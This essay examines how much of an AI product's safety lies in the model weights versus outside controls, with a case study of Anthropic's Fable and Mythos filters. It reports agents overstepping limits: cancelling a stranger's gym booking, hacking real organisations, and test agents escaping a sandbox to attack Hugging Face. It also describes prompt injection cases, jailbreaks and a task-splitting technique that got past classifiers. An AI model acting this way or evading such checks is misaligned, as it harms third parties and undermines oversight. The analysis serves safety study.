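# How much of an AI product's safety lies outside the model

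## What is the model, and what is the rest of the product?

An AI product such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a trained model and the ordinary software around it. The model is a neural network whose behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training gives the network its knowledge and skill, and also its tendency to refuse some requests and treat others with caution. On its own, the network only turns text into more text. It cannot check who is asking, open a mailbox or keep a record. The surrounding software does those things and supports many of the product's safeguards, including filters, permissions, logs, identity checks and staff review. An outside control is any safeguard that is not in the weights.

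OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, separate the model from the rest of the product in much the same way. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document covers the model and not the whole product, which also has monitoring, policy enforcement and other layers. Anthropic divides an agent (a model that plans and takes actions, rather than only answering) into four parts: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools it can use, and the environment it runs in. It warns that a well-trained model is still open to attack through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. This framing accurately describes how the products work, though it also suits the companies because it gives customers part of the responsibility for configuring them safely.

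### The path of one request

Suppose a person asks Claude to "summarise this contract and email it to my lawyer", and the contract is an attachment in their Gmail account. Anthropic has documented most of what happens next, and ChatGPT has counterparts to several of the steps.

The person first logs in. Anthropic asks for a government ID and a live selfie only for a few uses, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, and an outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images. OpenAI also occasionally asks for ID, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* For this request, the Google login matters more. The person must sign in to Google to use the connector (a link between Claude and another service), and Claude can then access only what that Google account can access, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. However capable the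 model is, it can't open a file that the account has no permission to open.

The product puts a system prompt in front of the person's words before they reach the model. This prompt is plain text containing standing instructions and background information. Claude's apps start every conversation with one. It describes current products, for instance, and encourages the model to discuss topics factually. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version for each current model, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic does not publish the versions for other chats, so outsiders can read only some of the system prompts.

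Next, a classifier checks the input. A classifier is a separate AI system that inspects requests or responses and can block or redirect them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that classifiers run on every request to the Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models and cover everything the model reads, including files and material from connectors. The contract itself can therefore trigger a block. A licence agreement for virology research might do so even if the person typed nothing about viruses. In the app, the product then normally reruns the request on a less capable model and tells the user about the switch. Some input checks don't rely on an AI's judgment. Anthropic also checks uploaded images against databases of known child abuse material using hashes, a sort of digital fingerprint, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

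The model then works in a loop, planning a step, taking it, receiving the result and planning again. The software that organises the loop and calls the tools is called a scaffold. Our request may pass through the model several times, once to find the email, again when the text of the contract comes back, and again to write the summary and the covering message. The habits from training apply on every pass, so the model might decline an illegal request or ask which lawyer the person means. Anthropic trains for the second habit too, by putting the model in ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing instead of assuming.

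The model can only request that the email be sent. The surrounding software either carries out that request or doesn't, depending on the tool permissions. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* describes the usual Gmail settings, which let tools that only read run automatically but require the user's approval for tools that write or delete. With those settings, Claude can open the contract freely but has to stop for approval before sending anything.

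In Auto mode, an automated check replaces the user's click. It allows actions it finds safe and blocks those it finds risky. In an October 2026 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic concedes that the check can miss risky actions, but argues that the click was also a weak control, because users of Claude Code, its programming tool, approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw. The change moved the decision to send an email from a person to an AI system without changing the model's weights.

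Classifiers also check what the model produces and can cut an answer off partway. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a design in which a detector that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, which receives the request and the response together. Having both matters because attackers use code words. An answer about "food flavorings" looks harmless without the request that defined the phrase to mean chemical reagents.

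After the email is sent, Anthropic keeps the chat and the data that the connector retrieved, and the user can remove both by deleting the chat. Businesses often also want an audit log of who did what, when and with which data. Some arrange zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store requests or responses after processing them.

Review can continue for some time after that. Anthropic summarises interactions and analyses the summaries by account, which can expose an influence campaign whose individual messages look harmless. It can then warn the user or close the account. OpenAI also runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations with its GPT-5.6 models.

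| Step | Control | In the weights? | Who operates it | Fixed rule or judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Account, occasional ID check, Google sign-in | Outside | Provider, Google, employer | Mostly fixed rule |
| Instructions | System prompt | Outside, but works through the model | Provider in its own apps, developer on the API | The model's judgment |
| Input check | Classifier, image matching | Outside | Provider; a developer can add more | AI judgment; image matching is a fixed rule |
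| Answer | Trained refusal and caution | In the weights | Provider, through training | The model's judgment |
| Tool permission | Allow, ask or block | Outside | User, employer or developer | Fixed rule for allow and block; a person's judgment for ask; AI judgment in Auto mode |
| Output check | Classifier | Outside | Provider; a developer can add more | AI judgment |
| Log | Stored chat, audit log | Outside | Provider, employer or developer | Fixed rule |
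| Later review | Pattern search, account closure | Outside | Provider | AI judgment, then often a person's |

Only one of the table's eight rows lies in the weights, but counting rows doesn't show how much of the safety lies outside them. A single row may prevent more harm than all the others combined, or it may prevent none. The same is true of longer lists. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the American research organisation RAND, lists fifteen families of security control, including access control, input validation, output checks, logging and runtime monitoring. This confirms that security specialists outside the AI companies recognise these layers, but experiments are needed to measure how much each one contributes.

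### Where the line blurs

The system prompt is the most familiar borderline case. It sits outside the weights, so a company can rewrite it in an afternoon without retraining anything, but it works only if the model follows it. An instruction such as "never email anyone outside the company" fails whenever something causes the model to ignore it. Disabling the email tool avoids this problem because it is a fixed control, an outside control that follows a set rule and does not depend on any AI's judgment.

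Some controls depend on both the model and the rest of the product. When a classifier suspects that a user is trying to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation. The detection happens outside the model, but the instructions work only if the model follows them. The low-compute detector in Anthropic's newer classifier design is harder to classify. It is a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. The probe counts as an outside control because it plays no part in writing the answer and Anthropic could remove it without retraining the model, but it would be useless without the particular network it reads.

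A control lies outside the model if somebody can change it without retraining the model. Whether it still works after the model has made a mistake is a separate question. A blocked tool stays blocked after such a mistake. A classifier may still work too, but it is an AI system with weights and errors of its own. Anthropic makes its classifiers out of Claude models, so one trick may sometimes fool both the model and the classifier.

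A refusal can come from the model itself or from a classifier outside it. Anthropic distinguishes the two, but software that calls Claude receives the same "refusal" signal for both and has to check another field to learn which classifier acted. Product names are also ambiguous. Anthropic tells developers that Claude Fable 5 "includes" safety classifiers and that Claude Mythos 5 does not, so the model's name here covers some of the controls outside it. A test result for "Fable 5" could therefore describe the network alone or the network behind its filters.

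### Four ways to reach the same model

A consumer plan is a free or paid account that an individual opens under standard terms. The provider supplies the system prompt and the classifiers, and the individual chooses which services to connect and which actions need approval.

Here, an enterprise plan means any account that an organisation buys and administers, including Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans. Employees use the same app, but an owner must enable a connector before any employee can sign in to it. The owner can also set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "blocked" for everyone, and Anthropic states that individual users cannot override the restriction. It suggests, for example, letting Claude search and summarise email but not send it. With that setting, Claude could write the summary in our example but could not send the email, regardless of the employee's request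 or any instructions in the contract. A business can also add its own controls, such as data loss prevention software, which inspects outgoing data and blocks what policy forbids.

Developers use the API to send requests to a model from their own software. Much of the app is missing here. Anthropic's updates to its app system prompts do not apply, and nobody sees an approval button unless the developer builds one. The provider's classifiers still run on many models, but if another model is to step in after a block, the developer has to arrange it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the developer's software gets a normal response that carries the refusal signal and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Developers can also screen input themselves. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* suggests filtering for known attack patterns or having a second model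 judge whether the content is harmful.

Finally, a person may use a chatbot that another company has built on the API, such as the help assistant on a bank's website. The bank is then the deployer, which puts the model to use, and OpenAI or Anthropic is the provider, which supplies it. The bank writes the system prompt, picks the tools and decides what to log on its side. OpenAI trains its models to rank the developer's instructions (here the bank's) above the user's, and to follow a set of hard rules that neither can override. The customer may not know which model is answering, let alone which filters are used with it.

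OpenAI observes that a model rarely has information about the safeguards outside it. The same trained behavior has to work in a bank's system with tight permissions and in a hobbyist's script with no restrictions, and caution that is excessive in one setting may be too little in the other.

### Prompt injection and the four kinds of harm

In a prompt injection attack, an AI follows instructions that someone has planted in text it reads. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a fairly harmless example. A person asks an AI to compare apartments, and one listing contains an instruction to choose it whatever the person's preferences are. If the AI follows the instruction, the person gets a poor recommendation. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a similar case, in which a job applicant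 hides a line in a CV instructing the AI to approve it for interview.

The attack works because a language model receives the system prompt, the user's request and the contract as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Training can teach it to give the user's words more weight, but nothing inside it enforces a boundary between commands and data. A well-designed database does enforce one, so nothing a visitor types into a form can run as a command. David C concludes that such attacks may never be completely prevented, and that designers should rely more on fixed controls over what the system can do.

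Injection is an attack on the user through the AI. In misuse, the user is the one who wants to cause harm, for example by getting help with malware or a biological weapon, and may try a jailbreak, which is a prompt meant to get around the model's safeguards. Asking the user for approval is no defence against misuse, since the user will approve. It can work well against injection, because if the contract contains an instruction to copy the summary to a stranger, the user may notice the extra address before the email goes.

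People can lose control of private data without an attacker. An email may go to the wrong lawyer, an employee may paste a client's file into a personal account, or a provider may keep a conversation longer than the user expected. In each case the model can behave as its makers intended, and the controls that matter are permissions, retention rules and inspection of outgoing data. A prompt injection can also cause a data loss, and shorter retention would not prevent the one in OpenAI's example, where an agent answers a malicious email by sending off the user's bank statements.

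Harm to the user from the conversation itself is a different case. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts instructions for self-harm and advice for a violent act under one heading, because in both the model does harm by doing what someone asked. But a person in crisis is the one in danger and usually isn't trying to defeat the safeguards, and a flat refusal may not help them. Anthropic consults ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, and uses its advice in training so that Claude can respond with care instead of refusing to engage. Such a conversation involves no action, like sending an email or a file, that the product could hold for approval. Classifiers, age rules and later review can still act, but the harm or help comes from the words the model writes.

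## Can a model be safe on its own?

Whether a text does harm often depends on facts the model never receives. This is the central point of *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They wrote mainly about misuse and concluded that most defences against it have to be outside the model.

Their main example is phishing. Language models can use public information to write convincing phishing emails tailored to one person. But such an email may contain only a reminder that a project deadline is near and a request to open a link, and an honest email could use the same words. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. A model could be guaranteed never to write a phishing email only if it refused to write any emails, including honest marketing.

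The essay makes the same argument about bioterrorism and propaganda. A would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask ordinary questions about synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of never helping one. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards.

This reasoning holds for an attacker who plans ahead, but it is weaker for a careless one, who may simply ask for an email that steals passwords and get a refusal. The biology example also relies on the claim that the information is already online and the laboratory work is the hard part. That was a judgment about the models of early 2024, and it may not hold for stronger ones. Agents complicate the argument further, because an agent that can read someone's mailbox and files has much more context than a chatbot answering one question. This context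 helps prevent mistakes when the user is honest, but it helps less against misuse, since the attacker chooses what the agent can read and can split a job into pieces that each look innocent.

Narayanan and Kapoor make four recommendations. First, defences should go where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Second, risk assessments should look at marginal risk, meaning what a new model adds to the risk from existing models and other technology. Third, red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Fourth, outsiders should lead the red teaming, because developers have an incentive not to discover harmful uses. A developer that found its model was useful for hacking, and could not prevent that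 use, would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

They also expect later review by the provider to work better than refusals. A reviewer can look at hundreds of queries from one account, and perhaps at an attack that has already happened, while the model has to judge each request as it arrives. In 2024 they had little reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little.

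### When the model is the right place to act

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied two months later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He agreed with several of their points but rejected the blanket rule. He argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that working out which takes skill.

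The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor ask where anyone can judge whether a use is safe and O'Keefe asks where a safeguard helps. Training a model to refuse can help even if the model can't judge every case, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that aligning models is not useless.

Some of the best examples for O'Keefe's side come from the essay he was answering, by Narayanan and Kapoor. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model needs no context to refuse to produce them. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar exception for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They also accept that studying models makes sense when people rely on bad legal or medical advice, because the fault is in the answer itself.

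The essay first listed intimate images of adults made without their consent as another exception, until a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person consented. Narayanan and Kapoor corrected the example but still thought it worthwhile for developers to make models refuse all requests for nude images, though not all requests for emails. So when people lose little by giving up a whole category of output, the model is a good place for the safeguard, even if it can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones within that category.

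A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) calls such measures capability control and distinguishes them from alignment, which depends on context and preferences, because they set hard limits that should hold even when someone tries to get around them. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* tested one such measure, filtering hazardous material out of the training data. A blocklist removed about 10% of the data with little effect on most benchmarks, and the resulting ignorance resisted tampering. That matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the provider's filters.

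Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data removes the need to check who is asking, but it also withholds that knowledge from vaccine researchers. A control outside the model can do better here. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes a grey zone in which the same output can be harmful or harmless depending on who requested it and why, and proposes giving specialised knowledge to legitimate users while blocking adversaries from it.

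Most misuse fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because users can hide their purpose. Loss of private data mostly fits too, because it depends on permissions and retention rules. Harm to users from the conversation itself fits O'Keefe's position better, although the model may not know the user's age or history. Prompt injection calls for both better training and fixed controls.

### The view from safety engineering

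Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in aircraft, spacecraft and industrial plants, argued in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that safety emerges from how the parts of a system interact. Nobody can tell whether a plant is safe by examining one valve, and a statement about the "safety of the valve" means nothing without the context. But an engineer can measure the valve's reliability on its own, which is the probability that it will meet its specification over time and under given conditions.

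One of her examples is an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. It was programmed to sound an alarm and leave every setting unchanged if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. One day it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, just after it had added catalyst to the reactor and had only begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and held the water at a low rate, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every component had worked as specified, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident.

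Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) that developers who try to make a model's outputs more dependable are working on reliability and calling it safety. Reliability isn't enough for safety, because accurate face recognition works just as well for someone who wants to persecute a minority. It isn't always necessary either. Weather models make mistakes, but aviation copes by correcting forecasts with live measurements and training pilots for sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that no model can be safe in isolation.

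Unlike a valve, a language model can sometimes notice that a rule no longer suits the situation, so the human operators in Leveson's paper are a better comparison. They often depart from written procedures for good reasons. But she warns that a decision can look sensible to the person making it and still be unsafe, because its effects depend on what people in other departments have decided. This is the same problem of missing context, described in people twenty years earlier. If skilled operators can't judge the safety of the whole plant from their own position in it, better judgment in a model won't fully solve the problem either.

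Leveson's alternative treats safety as a control problem. Engineers identify the hazardous states of the whole system, then design constraints that keep the system out of them. The method has a long record in other industries. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) favours it for AI but still lists its usefulness there as an open question.

### Safety and security

In a newer criticism, *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) argues that much of what AI companies call safety is really security. Following an international standard, he defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where society's current values determine what is tolerable. Security means enforcing a policy. The system's owner decides which states to permit, and a mechanism keeps the system out of all others.

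Society sets the standard for safety, which covers the whole system, including its users and any misuse that designers could reasonably foresee. Security often covers a single component and is judged by the standards of whoever wrote the policy. In Singhal's example, a gun in a locked box that only its owner can open is secure, but whether people are safe from guns depends on laws, liability, training and norms.

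He applies this to frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which leading developers commit to safeguards for models that cross certain capability thresholds. The developer chooses which risks to cover, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. Meta's framework, for instance, commits the company to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta itself decides which levels are acceptable.

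The fallacy in the title is the belief that a system is safe because its developer has installed a conscience in the most visible part, the model. This conscience is the model's trained judgment, which comes from the people who wrote its data, ranked its answers and drafted its principles. The model can refuse misuse that it recognises in a request, but it can't confirm what the user intends or what other software will do with the answer. Singhal also worries that after a failure the company will adjust the model, while the record omits the people who deployed it, connected it to tools and gave it a goal.

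Singhal considers how developers could reply. Their frameworks already assess deployment risk and assign responsibility within the company, so a model's capabilities are a reasonable place to start. He agrees, and he accepts that safeguards in the model are necessary, but he objects to stopping there and letting the developer decide for society which risks are tolerable. He says his claim is about definitions, and he leaves open the empirical question of how well the safeguards work.

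That leaves out how much harm each safeguard prevents, which is what a customer would most want to know. The distinction also doesn't favour outside controls over the model. A filter or a blocked tool enforces a boundary that its owner chose, just as a trained refusal does. Moving a safeguard out of the weights may make it more robust, but it still counts as security under Singhal's definitions.

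### The case for the model's judgment

Singhal concedes that no policy written in advance can anticipate every situation. Whoever configures an agent has to allow some actions, and the result then depends on what the model does within those limits.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian man who was fourth on the waitlist for a gym class and asked his AI agent, which ran on Claude, whether it could move him up. The agent found that the gym's booking software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested the flaw by removing the first person on the waitlist, which moved the man up to third. He hadn't asked for that and told the agent to undo it, but the agent couldn't restore the reservation.

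Lu and Bengio list the missing check in the gym's software as a failure of the system and the agent's behaviour as a failure of the model. Anthropic could not have fixed the gym's software, and the man could hardly have written a rule about a flaw he didn't know existed. Requiring his approval for every change might have saved the booking, if he had read the prompt carefully. A model that would not cancel a stranger's reservation would have prevented the harm under any settings. It would also behave the same way in a chat app, a browser agent or a developer's own script, whereas one company's permission settings protect only that company's account.

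Security tests of several Claude models provide more direct evidence. Outside testers told the agents that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online. The agents broke into the systems of three real organisations, using basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. As in the reactor accident, the instructions didn't match the system's actual state. In one incident an older model realised that its target was probably real and carried on, while in another a newer model reached the same conclusion and stopped. The outside control had failed both times, so whether the agent stopped depended on the model's judgment. This contrast is the best evidence in favour of relying on that judgment, but the incidents were separate, and something other than the model may explain the different outcomes.

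OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises in an isolated environment when they exploited a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part. One noted beforehand that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then reasoned, "Peers doing it. We should continue." That agent had enough context to recognise the problem and went ahead anyway, so missing context can't explain every model failure.

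*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) found a related weakness in a controlled test of 12 models. In each situation, an action was safe until the facts changed and made it harmful. Models often stuck with the original action, and the problem was 17.4 percentage points worse on safety tasks than on commonsense ones. In many failures, the model had correctly predicted the consequences. Guardrails that checked only the action could also miss the harm. The result therefore counts against simple outside checks as well as the models, because both need the context.

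Having the same judgment in every copy of a model also has a drawback. Singhal points out that the copies share the same defects, so one flaw in training reaches every deployment at once unless a later check catches it. Lu and Bengio conclude that agents need both better models and independent controls around them.

### What would count as evidence

People on the two sides of this question often measure different things. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use "upstream" for work on frontier models that isn't tied to a particular application, such as testing whether a model will explain how to make a bomb. "Downstream" safety is the traditional kind, which assesses a system in the setting where people use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads.

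A model that refuses to help phishers who hide their purpose, but still writes honest marketing emails, would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view of misuse. They would also look at marginal risk separately for each type of misuse. Support for O'Keefe's side would come from cases where changing the model reduces harm while the outside controls stay the same. The two Claude incidents come close to such a comparison, but a proper experiment would put both models in the same situation many times.

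Leveson, Dobbe and Singhal would first want to know what the system is, and even that can be hard to establish. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's written argument that its AI could not secretly pursue goals of its own. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" covered all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.

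Both sides could use the two tests that *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends, one before a developer adds any safeguards and one after. Comparing them shows the combined effect of the safeguards, but not how much comes from training and how much from outside controls. Suppose a model without refusal training helps with all of 100 harmful requests. Refusal training alone stops 80, a filter alone stops 80, and the two together stop 90. The filter appears to stop 10 requests if the developer adds it last and 80 if the developer adds it first. A fair account therefore has to include the results for no safeguards, training alone, the filter alone, and both. Those results still wouldn't settle whether the remaining 10 are tolerable, or for whom.

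## What do the provider's filters and access rules add?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that run on the same weights. Any customer can use Fable 5. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies, and it lacks some of Fable's filters. Any difference in what the two products will do for an attacker therefore has to come from outside the model. Anthropic has kept this arrangement through versions 5.1 and 5.2, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also describes the safeguards as the only difference.

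### How Fable hands a request to a weaker model

Fable's new classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Another classifier covers work on building frontier AI systems.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that the cyber filter uses the company's two-stage design. A probe screens all traffic, and a separate language model examines whatever the probe flags. The filter uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. In Claude's apps, blocked requests fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time.

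To train the cyber classifier, Anthropic collected forbidden exchanges about hacking, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and kept adding attacks from its automated red-teaming. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

An ordinary trained refusal could not do this job. To prove that a software flaw is dangerous, a defender may need a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a criminal needs the same thing. If the network had been trained to refuse both, Mythos would refuse them too.

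At launch, the filter for frontier AI work deliberately made Fable's help worse without telling the user, according to *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The methods included changing the prompt and adjusting the network's internal activity. Developers and researchers objected, and within two days Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback. An outside control can lower a product's quality without the user knowing, which is harder to do fairly than a plain block.

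### What the filters withhold

Tests of Mythos 5 with its safeguards off show how much ability the filters have to contain. In one test, Anthropic gave the model a set of known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and asked for a working exploit. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4%, while Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%. ExploitBench, an external benchmark, divides the work of exploiting a flaw into 16 measurable capabilities. Mythos 5 demonstrated 78% of them on average, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8.

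Anthropic did not publish Fable 5's own scores on these tests. The classifiers flagged runs so consistently (407 of 410 on ExploitBench) that Anthropic treats Fable's cyber performance as nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. If that is right, the filters cut the success rate on the Firefox test by about nine-tenths without changing the weights. In another set of offensive cyber tests, Anthropic turned off the fallback so that a block stopped the response, and Fable made no progress.

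Nobody tried to evade the filters in those offensive tests, so the results show what happens to an attacker who asks openly. The flags on ExploitBench came after 27 turns on average, so the model had often worked for a while before the classifiers reacted.

A blocked attacker can still use Opus 4.8 and could have gone to it directly. The filters therefore remove only the risk that Fable adds beyond the fallback model, so the choice of fallback matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 reports that the newer Opus 5 produced working Firefox exploits in 52.4% of attempts. That is probably why most Claude apps still send Fable 5.2's flagged cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8, even though they send biology requests to Opus 5, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes.

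### Attempts to get past the filters

Before launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic reports that over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all of the tasks in an area. According to the system card, however, the estimate of about 1,000 hours comes from roughly 100,000 attempts in a public contest on Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had given similar safeguards. Those attempts produced two jailbreaks, each for a single, simpler task. A private contest on Fable itself drew 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

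The contestants also faced restrictions that a real attacker might not. They had no API access, so they could not heavily automate their attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

Anthropic's own automated attacker had up to 400 turns with the target model and could rewind or start again whenever a filter stopped it. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short hacking tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, each with its default safeguards. It got Fable 5 to complete 5%. These are different models, so the comparison is less clean than the one between Fable and Mythos, but the gap is large. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made partial progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short testing period.

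Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, supply an exploit. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both models under a US government order, then brought Fable back on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models. It also reports that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

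The bounty's clean record was therefore weaker evidence than it looked. But the repair took less than three weeks, and Anthropic made it by replacing a filter, without changing the model's weights. Repairing a trained refusal would have required more training, which could have changed the model's behaviour elsewhere.

A better classifier may not stop an attacker who splits the work of building an exploit between two models. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack the safeguards, spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions, however, it obtained an exploit by asking Fable only for pieces that looked defensive or educational and using a less capable model for the crucial attacking parts. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the real objective.

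Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results without Fable's help. Even so, splitting a job this way hides its purpose from both the model and a filter that inspects one conversation at a time. By default, Anthropic keeps traffic to these models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests, but those records wouldn't include anything the attacker did on another company's model.

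### The cost in harmless requests

Anthropic set the first filters to block too much. Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product, called the approach "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. In early data, under 5% of sessions triggered a fallback, but that average includes all users, most of whom had no reason to mention viruses or exploits. Biologists triggered it far more often, because Fable launched with a filter that caught almost all biology queries, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered the filter "sometimes comically" broad.

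Anthropic's reason for using a broad filter was that good and bad uses of biology can look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The broad filter also let Anthropic release the model to everybody else several weeks earlier than a precise one would have.

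In August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the classifier's training data with advice from experts, then generated new data and retrained it. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework now mostly reach Fable. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional drug development. As a safety margin, the classifier also blocks requests that resemble dangerous ones but are very probably harmless.

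The cyber filter became stricter before it became looser. The classifier Anthropic added in July flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, and many users thought Fable had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking firm found the weights unchanged, with a classifier routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Fable 5.1, released in September, lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks the same search in compiled programs. Software owners usually have the source code and attackers often don't, so the rule favours defenders without requiring identity checks. Fable 5.1 also raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, though more than Opus 5. According to paddo, its cyber safeguards still interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking, which is why it scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on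 Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the filters now reduce performance very little on that benchmark.

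Fewer blocks are an improvement only if the filter still catches attacks. There is some evidence that 5.1's filter does, because Anthropic's automated attacker had about as little success against 5.1 as against Fable 5. Gray Swan, a security company, also used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful queries and 100 that could serve harmful or harmless purposes. It got useful information for two queries, both from the ambiguous group. Anthropic says that 5.2's safeguards are as strong as its predecessor's.

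### Trusted access

A trusted access programme is an identity control that checks the customer as well as the request, roughly as *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposed. An organisation applies, Anthropic vets it, and its account then gets fewer filters on the same model weights.

Which filters Anthropic removes depends on the user's field. Members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software, got Mythos 5 without the cyber filters. The biology programme that Anthropic planned at launch would remove the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cyber filters.

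Access has widened since then. By September, when Anthropic released version 5.1, Mythos was open to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access (Pogorelec, *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, 2026). Project Glasswing had by then verified at least 129,000 software flaws (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). Defenders might have found some of those flaws with weaker models, but the number gives an idea of how much useful work a ban on the whole subject could have prevented.

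Anthropic also offers the same ability inside a narrower product. In August, it began giving enterprise security teams vulnerability scans by Mythos 5, with safeguards and mandatory human review (Mboizi, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits*). Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1, scans a company's code and suggests patches for a person to check. Every Claude Enterprise customer can use it without the vetting that direct access to Mythos requires. The product instead limits what customers can ask the model to do.

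OpenAI similarly gives only vetted security researchers, government partners and companies unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models, according to Axios. Anthropic lists one OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber, beside Mythos 5.2 in a table of cyber results. The name alone does not show whether GPT-6 Cyber is a public model with fewer filters or one with additional training. Without that information, OpenAI's programme can't serve as a second comparison of the same weights with and without filters.

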